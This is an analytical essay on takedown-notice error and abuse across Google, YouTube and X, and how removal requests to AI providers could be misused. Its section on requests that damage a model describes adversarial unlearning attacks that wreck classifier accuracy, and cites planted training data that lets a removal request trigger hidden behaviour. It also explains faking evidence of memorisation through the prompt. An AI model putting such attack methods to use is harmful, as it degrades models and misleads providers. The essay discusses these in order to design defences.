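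The two groups of senders also made different mistakes. According to Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017), the problems in automated notices were mostly misidentified works, while those in small rightsholders' notices were mostly weak claims. Better matching software would help with misidentified works, but not with claims from senders who misunderstand what copyright covers.

### Notices by the billion

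Google Search received about 18 million requests a month in the period that Urban and colleagues studied. From May to September 2026 it received about 550 million a month, as Van der Sar reports in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. Spending one minute on each of the 5 billion addresses reported in 2025 would have required about 42,000 full-time reviewers. Software sends most of these notices, and other software almost certainly processes them.

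TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that, of the addresses in the 2025 requests, Google removed about 54% from its results. Another 35% weren't in its index, so it blocked them in advance, and 8% were repeats. Google took no action on roughly 3%, a category that covers requests it found a problem with. Every year some senders target Wikipedia entries, *New York Times* articles and government websites. Google usually catches these mistakes when the site is well known, so a small blog is presumably at greater risk of wrongful removal.

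The 2013 error rates do not apply to these numbers. One company, Link-Busters, reported 3.2 billion of the 2025 addresses on behalf of book publishers. It targets pirate libraries almost entirely and has a good record for accuracy. An average error rate across all addresses would mostly reflect that one sender, and would be a poor guide to the risk for people who receive notices from others.

Outsiders also depend on Google to publish the data. Google's public summary stopped updating in early May 2026, and Van der Sar had to work out the later figures from a 16-gigabyte download.

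### What disputes on YouTube reveal

YouTube handles more than 99% of its copyright actions through Content ID, software that compares uploads with reference files from approved rightsholders. When the software finds a match, the rightsholder can block the video or take its advertising revenue. Rightsholders choose the revenue more than 90% of the time.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 0.51% of that year's claims, or about 12.8 million, and won 67% of those disputes. These figures are consistent with error rates from about 0.35%, if every undisputed claim was correct, to 67%, if undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones. The low end is more plausible because people are more likely to object when they have a good case, but the digital rights group EFF argues that low dispute rates don't account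 for creators who feel pressured not to object. A win also doesn't prove that the claim was false, since uploaders win by default if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days.

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, avoided this problem by testing Content ID themselves. They uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and checked which ones were flagged. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They found that the matching technology was advanced, and attributed the wrongful flags to copyright trolls, who claim music they have no right to claim.

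The 45% is the share of uploads without claimable music that Content ID flagged, not the share of its claims that are wrong. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 uploads contain music that someone can rightly claim and 100 don't. At the audit's rates, Content ID would flag 495 of the 900 and 45 of the 100, so about 8% of its flags would be wrong. The real mix is unknown, but 8% would be more than twenty times the 0.35% estimated from disputes alone.

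Honest mistakes can spread quickly in a system like this. YouTube describes a news channel that supplied NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as reference material. The channel ended up making claims against everyone else who used the footage, including NASA.

YouTube also accepts removal requests through a public web form and two tools that fewer people can use. Its figures for the second half of 2023 show how much the results differ across these three routes. "False ownership claims" are requests that YouTube's reviewers rejected as likely deliberate lies about who owned the work.

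| Tool | Who can use it | Videos removed (%) | False ownership claims (%) | Otherwise invalid (%) | Removals that drew a counter-notice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 86.3 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Copyright Match Tool | Approved users | 94.9 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Enterprise web form | Approved users | 98.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The rate of false ownership claims through the public form was still above 6% in 2025. This rate includes only the false claims that YouTube caught. Any that fooled its reviewers are in the "removed" column with the valid requests. The rate for the enterprise form was zero, which may be because its users are honest or because YouTube checks them less.

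### Few people object

Counter-notices, in which uploaders formally object to a removal, are supposed to correct these errors. None of the requests in the samples Urban and colleagues examined had led to a counter-notice, and the hosts they interviewed called the procedure impractical. On YouTube, uploaders filed about 267,000 counter-notices in 2025, equal to 9.9% of removals through the public form. That is low, but Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers earlier figures, describes YouTube's rates as very high compared with those of other hosts.

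YouTube also rejects most counter-notices at the first step. In the 2023 figures, it passed 21% on to the claimant and rejected 76%. Some uploaders left out their address, which the law requires, and others wrote that they had credited the owner, which isn't permission. Uploaders make plenty of mistakes too, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that YouTube treated them unfairly.

Disputes that reach the final stage are more revealing. In 2025, 10,698 Content ID disputes got to the point where the claimant had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit. Some claimants probably had good claims that weren't worth the legal fees, but it is hard to believe that this explains nearly all the cases where the claimant didn't sue.

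The process can go badly even for someone who objects, as it did for the musician Samantha Shokin. In October 2026, Media Nov Records claimed her recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. She had posted the recording on YouTube five years earlier. The company sells a tool that files takedowns automatically. It also posts large numbers of AI-generated videos on YouTube, on 500 channels according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026).

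Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube removed Shokin's video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov didn't reply to her. When the news site 404 Media emailed the company, Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes, saying that the video had earned no money and nobody had watched it, although it had 125,000 views.

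### Notices sent to hurt a rival or bury a story

YouTube's list of common abusers includes competitors, impersonators, and "reputation managers", who use copyright complaints to remove unflattering material. YouTube terminates tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools.

In November 2023, Google sued two people whom it believed to be in Vietnam, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false takedown notices. The notices targeted more than 117,000 web addresses. According to Google, the two wanted to push rival sellers of printed T-shirts out of its search results.

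Backdating makes a false notice harder to detect. Suppose a businessman wants to hide a newspaper's report of his fraud conviction. A reputation firm copies the report onto a new website, gives the copy an earlier date, and sends Google a notice claiming that the newspaper stole the text. Comparing the two pages, the test that exposed one request in 25 in the 2013 sample, wouldn't catch this one because the text matches perfectly. If Google accepts the notice, the newspaper's page stays online but no longer appears in searches for the businessman, and the newspaper may not notice for months.

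Researchers could trace this practice because Google sends copies of the notices it receives to Lumen, a public archive. Without the archive, each notice would have looked like an ordinary private dispute. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at Lumen, described more than 30,000 notices that appeared to belong to an organised backdating campaign. In 2023 journalists working with the non-profit Forbidden Stories reported, based on leaked documents, that Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm, had used false copyright complaints for its clients.

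The lawsuit and the archive show that some people will forge evidence to remove true and lawful material, and that a company reading notices one at a time may not recognise the pattern. Neither source shows how common abuse is.

### Intimate images that stay up

Victims of intimate image abuse often have the opposite problem, because hosts leave up pictures that they should remove. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this on X, formerly Twitter. They generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to make sure that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, then reported 25 of the 50 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity.

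X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the other 25 posts and took no action against the accounts behind them.

The experiment was small, and its 50 reports weren't fully independent because X seemed to handle copyright reports about the same woman in batches. But even if each woman counts only once in each group, a split of five removals to none would happen by chance about once in 252 times. A stronger objection is that X's nudity form, unlike its copyright form, asked for official identification, which may have counted against reports from fictitious people. The posts also averaged only eight views, and X might respond faster to a picture that is spreading.

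The same result shows how little X checked the copyright notices. The women had no copyright to enforce, and their street addresses were picked at random by the researchers, yet X removed every picture. X had asked for more detail when a trial notice was too short, so it apparently checked whether the form was complete but not whether the claim was true. A dishonest requester could presumably exploit the same weakness.

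Copyright is a poor tool for victims. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a victim can use it to remove a selfie but not a picture that a former partner took. X also passes the name and address in a copyright complaint to the person who posted the picture, which could endanger a victim hiding from that person. When Li and colleagues reported one copy of a picture in a trial, X left an identical copy up, even on the same account.

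Other websites are much slower than X. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied more than 54,000 copyright reports of intimate images, covering over 85 million web addresses. For non-commercial requests, Google removed more than half of the addresses from its search results within 48 hours. But the websites took more than 45 days to remove the typical picture, and removed only 5.39% within 48 hours. The sites that appeared most often in the reports were small ones, whose operators may be less afraid of a lawsuit.

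These studies predate the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), lead researcher Qiwei Li concludes that getting images removed takes legal pressure rather than goodwill. Li also warns that a law forcing fast removal may remove other material along with the abuse, and that victims still have to search for the pictures and report them again on each new site.

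It is too early to judge how often requests under the Act are mistaken or abusive. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites complaints from people whose pictures are still online after 48 hours. These complaints will help reveal under-removal, but not lawful pictures removed by mistake. The Act also doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject. The legal critique *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* argues that the removal system may reach a broader range of material than the Act's criminal ban.

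### Why wrong notices succeed

Sending a notice costs almost nothing, especially for a company whose software has already found a million matches. If 4% of those matches are wrong, other people bear nearly all of the harm from the 40,000 mistakes. Large rightsholders told Urban and colleagues that they use various methods to limit errors, but the vast majority of automated claims receive no in-depth human review.

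A host has good reason to obey a doubtful notice. Let q be the chance that the notice is valid, L the host's expected loss if it leaves infringing material up, and c its loss if it removes lawful material. Removing the material is cheaper whenever

q × L > (1 − q) × c, or equivalently q > c / (L + c)

Suppose a wrongful removal costs the host $10 in lost advertising and goodwill, and leaving an infringing song up costs it $30,000, the usual maximum award for one work. The host should then remove anything with more than about a 1 in 3,000 chance of infringing. The real pressure is weaker because few owners sue. If only one valid notice in 1,000 would have led to that award, the expected loss from leaving an infringing song up falls to $30 and the threshold rises to 25%. Checking the notice also costs money: a reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on it costs the host $10, as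 much as a wrongful removal.

The Take It Down Act pushes harder in the same direction, because its fines make L very large and its protection for good-faith removals makes c very small. This may be justified, since X ignored victims when it faced no such pressure.

The person who posted the material loses the most from a wrongful removal and has the hardest time correcting it. Filing a counter-notice reveals an anonymous critic's name and address to the company they criticised and risks a lawsuit that most people can't afford, so many would rather lose the video. A business that depends on YouTube for its income may lose most of a video's audience while it waits for the claimant to respond.

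Senders risk little by comparison, because section 512 makes them pay only for claims they knew were false. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music over its notice against a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. An appeal court ruled that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that an honest belief is enough, even if it is unreasonable. The case settled in 2018. Companies with lawyers do better. In 2019 YouTube sued a man who, it alleged, had used false notices to extort money from people who made Minecraft videos, and within a few months he agreed to pay $25,000. But a judgment may be worth nothing against a sender who hides their identity behind 65 false accounts.

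Over-removal is not inevitable. Most of the hosts that Urban and colleagues interviewed still received few notices and had people read them, and the researchers thought this worked well. For the other hosts, they recommended making senders swear that the whole claim is accurate, not just that they are authorized to act for the owner. They also proposed larger damages for false notices, an easier standard of proof, an end to the waiting period before removed material is restored, and a central public archive of notices.

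YouTube reserves its most powerful tools for senders it has approved, and the much lower rate of detected abuse in those tools suggests that this helps. But Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID protected the major labels' music more effectively than independent labels' music, and they attributed the difference mainly to YouTube's rules about who can use the tool.

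## How removal requests to models could be misused

AI providers face many of the pressures that lead web hosts to comply with unfounded takedown notices. But a model has no uploader, and its provider has more ways to respond than taking down a page, so mistakes would probably take a different form and be harder to notice.

### What carries over from the web

Someone with a catalogue of 10,000 songs could use software to ask a chatbot for each one and file a complaint about every answer that looks similar to the song. Signatories of the European code have to accept complaints electronically, and the code doesn't require a sworn statement.

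Evidence of memorisation is also easy to fake. A chatbot will repeat text from its prompt, so a dishonest requester could paste in a newspaper article, ask the chatbot to repeat it, and submit only the answer as proof that the model had memorised the article. A provider can catch this by running the prompt the requester claims to have used, though this takes time.

The penalties are at least as lopsided for model providers as they are for hosts. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* describes a false copyright notice that briefly took down critical coverage of a search marketing firm. Someone who sends a false request to a model provider may risk even less than the sender of that notice did, because section 512's penalty for lying applies to notices sent under that section, which probably don't include letters about a chatbot's answers.

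### What changes without an uploader

When YouTube removes a video, the uploader finds out and can object. Blocking a news story in a chatbot instead harms users who might have asked about it later, and nobody notifies them. *From safe harbours to AI harbours* points out that several companies may share responsibility for an AI output, including those that supplied the data, trained the model and built the product. A user who suspects a wrongful removal may not know which company to ask.

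Most users wouldn't suspect that a model had unlearned something, because it tends to give a vague or wrong answer, and chatbots do that anyway. The mistake is obvious when a model denies that the Harry Potter books exist, but few people would notice if it left out a local businessman's fraud conviction. The Future of Free Speech (2025) reviewed eight major AI developers and describes the available information about their training data and development as limited, so outsiders would struggle to trace such a gap to a removal request.

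Removing a newspaper story from a model affects every user, and changing the weights can damage related knowledge that nobody asked to remove. The newspaper's page stays online, though, and a chatbot that searches the web may find it. A filter can then do more harm than unlearning, because it can block the story even after the chatbot has fetched it, whereas an unlearned model could still summarise the page.

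A mistaken filter entry is much easier to undo than a change to the weights, though, especially once the provider has published them.

### When removal costs money

Removing a page costs a host almost nothing, but changing a model's weights takes computing time and new tests. This might make a provider more willing to resist. As with hosts, let q be the chance that a request is valid, L the expected loss from ignoring a valid one, and c the loss from honouring an invalid one. If k is the cost of carrying out the removal, honouring the request is cheaper when

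q > (c + k) / (L + c)

Suppose L is $30 and c is 10 cents because hardly anyone will miss the material. If changing the weights for one song costs $5,000, the right-hand side is far above 1, so the provider will refuse even a request it knows to be valid. If adding a filter entry costs nothing, the threshold is about 0.3%, so the provider will block almost anything it is asked to.

I made up these amounts, but the pattern should hold for most realistic ones because filtering is so much cheaper than unlearning. But if the provider removes 1,000 songs in the same $5,000 update, k falls to $5 and the threshold to about 17%. Batching requests this way makes unlearning affordable, but it also removes much of the provider's reason to turn down doubtful ones.

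### A rough estimate

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 removal requests. If 28% are questionable, as in the 2013 sample of notices to Google, and the provider honours 97.5% of all requests, as Google did then, it will honour about 273 questionable ones. This is a rough estimate, and other assumptions give very different results.

| Share of requests counted as wrong | Wrong requests honoured if the provider honours 97.5% | Wrong requests honoured if it honours half |
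|---|---|---|
| 4% (clear mismatches only) | 39 | 20 |
| 28% (all questionable requests) | 273 | 140 |
| 70% (the Google Image Search sample) | 683 | 350 |

The 273 assumes that every questionable request is wrong, which is too pessimistic, since a badly written notice can have a good claim behind it. It also assumes that the provider honours bad requests as readily as good ones. On the other hand, requests to models may come from individuals more often than from large rightsholders, and the Image Search sample suggests that individuals make more mistakes. (One person sent over half of that sample, so 70% is probably too high.)

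The number of wrongful removals doesn't measure harm either. If a provider wrongly blocks the lyrics of 272 forgotten songs and one true report of a politician's fraud, most of the harm comes from granting the single request to block the report.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

The best-known early case suggests that providers will filter broadly. In November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT failed when it had to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media found that typing one of the names it tested anywhere in a prompt stopped the reply. The names worked normally in OpenAI's developer API, so the block was a filter in ChatGPT and not a change to the model.

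Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed corporate misconduct, but ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, about a month after the threat ChatGPT was failing on his whole name. Techdirt thinks OpenAI hard-coded blocks on names to avoid nuisance legal threats. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't explain its list of blocked names to Ars Technica, and ChatGPT still worked with the name of Mark Walters, who had actually sued.

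ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, a law professor and political commentator. He wrote about it but had not sued anyone, and he told 404 Media that OpenAI never contacted him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) objects that for more than a year, people who tried to research him with ChatGPT got an error message. OpenAI could have blocked only the false accusation, but blocking his name was easier, and it also removed everything true about him.

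Blocking "David Mayer" was a different kind of mistake. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name in error, and it lifted the block about a week after the Reddit discussion began. Hundreds or thousands of people may have that name. As Ars Technica notes, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Someone with no connection to any complaint could also add a blocked name to a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading the page.

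People found these blocks because ChatGPT failed visibly. If OpenAI had instead trained the model to give a bland answer about Turley, people might not have noticed the change.

Well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are harder to find. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, took up Turley's complaint and accused ChatGPT of extreme bias. But the blocked names also include an Australian mayor and a business news presenter, so the blocking seems to reflect legal caution more than politics. OpenAI's limits on Sora videos of Martin Luther King presumably stopped some fair satire and commentary as well as abuse, though it isn't clear how much.

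### Requests that damage the model

A hostile requester might try to damage the model itself. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unlearn and Burn* on models that classify images. Their attacker asked the provider to remove images that looked like real training images but contained tiny alterations. After the provider applied gradient ascent, a crude unlearning method, accuracy on new images fell as low as 3.6% on one standard dataset and 0.4% on another.

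Those are worst cases in which the attacker had full access to the model. With more limited access, the average loss was between 10 and 62 percentage points, depending on the collection and the number of pictures. Even then, the attacker had to see how the model performed after many trial removals, and a provider that updates its model monthly wouldn't allow that.

Huang and colleagues tried six ways of checking the submitted pictures. None reliably caught the altered ones without also rejecting honest requests, such as those with a compressed copy of the original. Providers can defend themselves better by ignoring the submitted file and removing the closest match in their own training data. But an attacker can still do harm by choosing which pictures to submit. Removing the worst selection of ten genuine training pictures raised the model's error rate on the remaining training data to 30.9%,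 compared with 3.8% for an ordinary selection.

The experiments covered only image classifiers and gradient-ascent methods. The researchers consider the present risk low because few companies use unlearning. Research on language models is newer. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies malicious requests that aim to change both a model's answer and the reasoning it displays. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reviews earlier attacks in which someone plants material in the training data so that a later removal request triggers hidden behaviour.

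Removal requests made in good faith can also damage a model. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that unlearning becomes unstable when the forget set doesn't match what the model memorised. Unlearning material the model has barely learned can still change the weights a lot, which harms other knowledge for no benefit. A music publisher that requests removal of its whole catalogue when the model has memorised only ten of the songs could therefore make the model worse without meaning to.

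*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that requesters supply only a name and that the provider work out what to remove. This prevents requesters from submitting doctored files, but when several people share a name, such as David Mayer, the provider has to decide which of them the request is about.

### The case against a takedown duty

Free-expression groups doubt that lawmakers should copy the web's takedown procedure at all. EFF (2025) calls the takedown system in the NO FAKES Act one of the bill's worst features. Trendacosta (2026), writing for EFF in *Tell Congress*, warns that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship". EFF also argues that the Take It Down Act threatens free expression, privacy and due process while doing little for victims.

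The industry group NetChoice objects to the NO FAKES Act's penalties. A service that ignores the takedown rules could owe up to $750,000 per work, while one that tries in good faith to follow them would owe $25,000. NetChoice expects services to remove lawful material to avoid the risk of penalties. The bill mostly exempts the makers of general-purpose models, but a similar duty on them would also encourage them to remove lawful material.

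The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, also opposes the milder duty that model providers have accepted in Europe. CCIA's *AI Act* (2025) calls the code's complaint-handling rules disproportionate, outside the scope of the AI Act and a source of legal uncertainty.

CCIA's *The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025) assumes that each notice takes 15 to 30 minutes of staff time, or $9 to $30, and estimates that a start-up hosting 10 million files would pay $1.64 million in the first year. About two-thirds of that is for fingerprinting users' uploads, which a duty to remove material from a model wouldn't require. Reading 1,000 requests at CCIA's rates would cost $9,000 to $30,000. A company that can afford to train a large model can afford that, but a small business running a downloaded model might struggle.

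CCIA and R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act* both objected that the bill had no counter-notice process, which its sponsors have since added. The industry is divided over the bill, and Google's YouTube supports it. CCIA argues that takedown duties favour large companies that can spread the cost. YouTube already has many of the systems needed to handle takedowns.

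Another objection to a duty is that a provider can't foresee what each user will do with an output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* compares generative models to the personal computer, which can help someone commit fraud or write a Broadway musical. If the law held providers responsible for every harmful use, they would have to block a great many harmless ones.

Rightsholders reply that the existing rules are too weak. Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice obligations seem to favor platform providers* reports their complaint that the code lacks ways to enforce their rights and make providers document their sources. According to Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*, the record industry body IFPI welcomed the AI Act itself in 2024 because it gave rightsholders their first enforcement tools.

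The experiment on X supports the rightsholders' view that voluntary procedures aren't enough, since X removed none of the 25 nude pictures reported under its own policy. If companies have no legal duty to act on removal requests, a requester may have to sue, which most songwriters, unlike large publishers, can't afford.

But this better supports requiring providers to investigate and answer complaints than requiring them to remove whatever someone reports. The European code takes roughly that approach, since signatories must act diligently but can reject "manifestly unfounded" complaints. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the code's third draft contained no express commitment to act on complaints.

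### Checking requests before acting

Requiring proof of ownership or identity would make false requests harder to send. A music publisher can cite a registration or a collecting society's records, and a person asking about their own face can show identification. This would stop careless senders and many impersonators, but a forger with a backdated web page might still succeed. The requirement would also burden people who need help quickly, and a woman hiding from a former partner may not want to hand over her identification.

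Before changing the weights, a provider should check that the model has memorised the work, as well as that the requester owns it. It can test for memorisation by taking its own copy of the text and measuring the probability the model assigns to it. This would expose a requester who got the model to reproduce an article by pasting it into the prompt, and would avoid pointless unlearning of songs the model has barely memorised. The test works less well for a character or a face, because there is no single text to measure.

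### Making removals visible

Public logs of removal requests would let people find removals that are otherwise invisible, much as the Lumen archive let people find backdated notices to Google. A provider could publish who made each request, which work it concerned, and whether the provider filtered the output or changed the weights. A newspaper could then search the log for its own stories.

A public log of removal requests could endanger people who make privacy requests, since an entry about someone's home address would reveal that the model could once produce it. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* cites research showing that attackers who compare a model before and after unlearning can sometimes recover the deleted data, and with a detailed log they would know what to look for. Providers could publish only totals for privacy requests and let vetted researchers inspect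 the details.

Notifying users partly makes up for the lack of an uploader who could contest a removal. A chatbot could say that the provider blocked a lyric after a complaint, name the company that complained, and link to a way to object, instead of showing an unexplained error. Anyone who wanted the lyric for a review could then object. Under the U.S. Senate committee's text of the NO FAKES Act, by contrast, only the person who uploaded the material can file a counter-notice.

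Telling users about a removal works much better with a filter than with unlearning, because a filter can identify which entry it matched, while an unlearned model just gives a bad answer. For false accusations, the message would have to be vague. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, would hardly want it to tell users that it had blocked a murder claim about him.

### Keeping mistakes reversible

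A provider can limit the damage from a bad request by filtering first and changing the weights later. It could block a lyric within a day, publish the request, and remove the song from the weights in the next monthly update only if nobody has raised a good objection. The requester gets quick relief, and a mistaken block is very easy to reverse during that first month. A company that plans to publish its weights has to settle disputes before it releases them.

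Filtering first will lead to over-blocking unless the filter entries are narrow. In Hood's case, the filter should have blocked the false claim about prison but not his name. A filter like this is harder to build because the software has to recognise the claim in many wordings, but current language models can do this reasonably well.

Expiry dates would remove filter entries that nobody needs any more. If entries lapsed after two years unless the requester renewed them, the block on Hood's name would have come up for review in 2025, and a song that had gone out of copyright would become available again. Requiring victims of intimate image abuse to keep renewing their requests would be cruel, so those entries should stay until the victim asks to remove them. Unlearning already expires in a sense, since the provider has to repeat it for each new model.

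### Making false claims expensive

Penalties for false claims would make the risks less one-sided. If one false notice in 1,000 led to the NO FAKES Act's minimum penalty of $25,000, the expected cost of each false notice would be $25. A company whose software sends 40,000 wrong notices would expect to pay $1 million, which is a good reason to check its matches. But a reputation firm that charges a client thousands of dollars to suppress one story could treat $25 as a business expense, and a sender with a fake name would pay nothing.

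Under the bill, an uploader, a right holder or a service injured by a false notice can sue for the penalty. Models usually have no uploader, and a provider that has spent a few cents on a filter entry has little reason to sue. A regulator would probably have to enforce the penalty, and it would need a log of requests to find the worst offenders.
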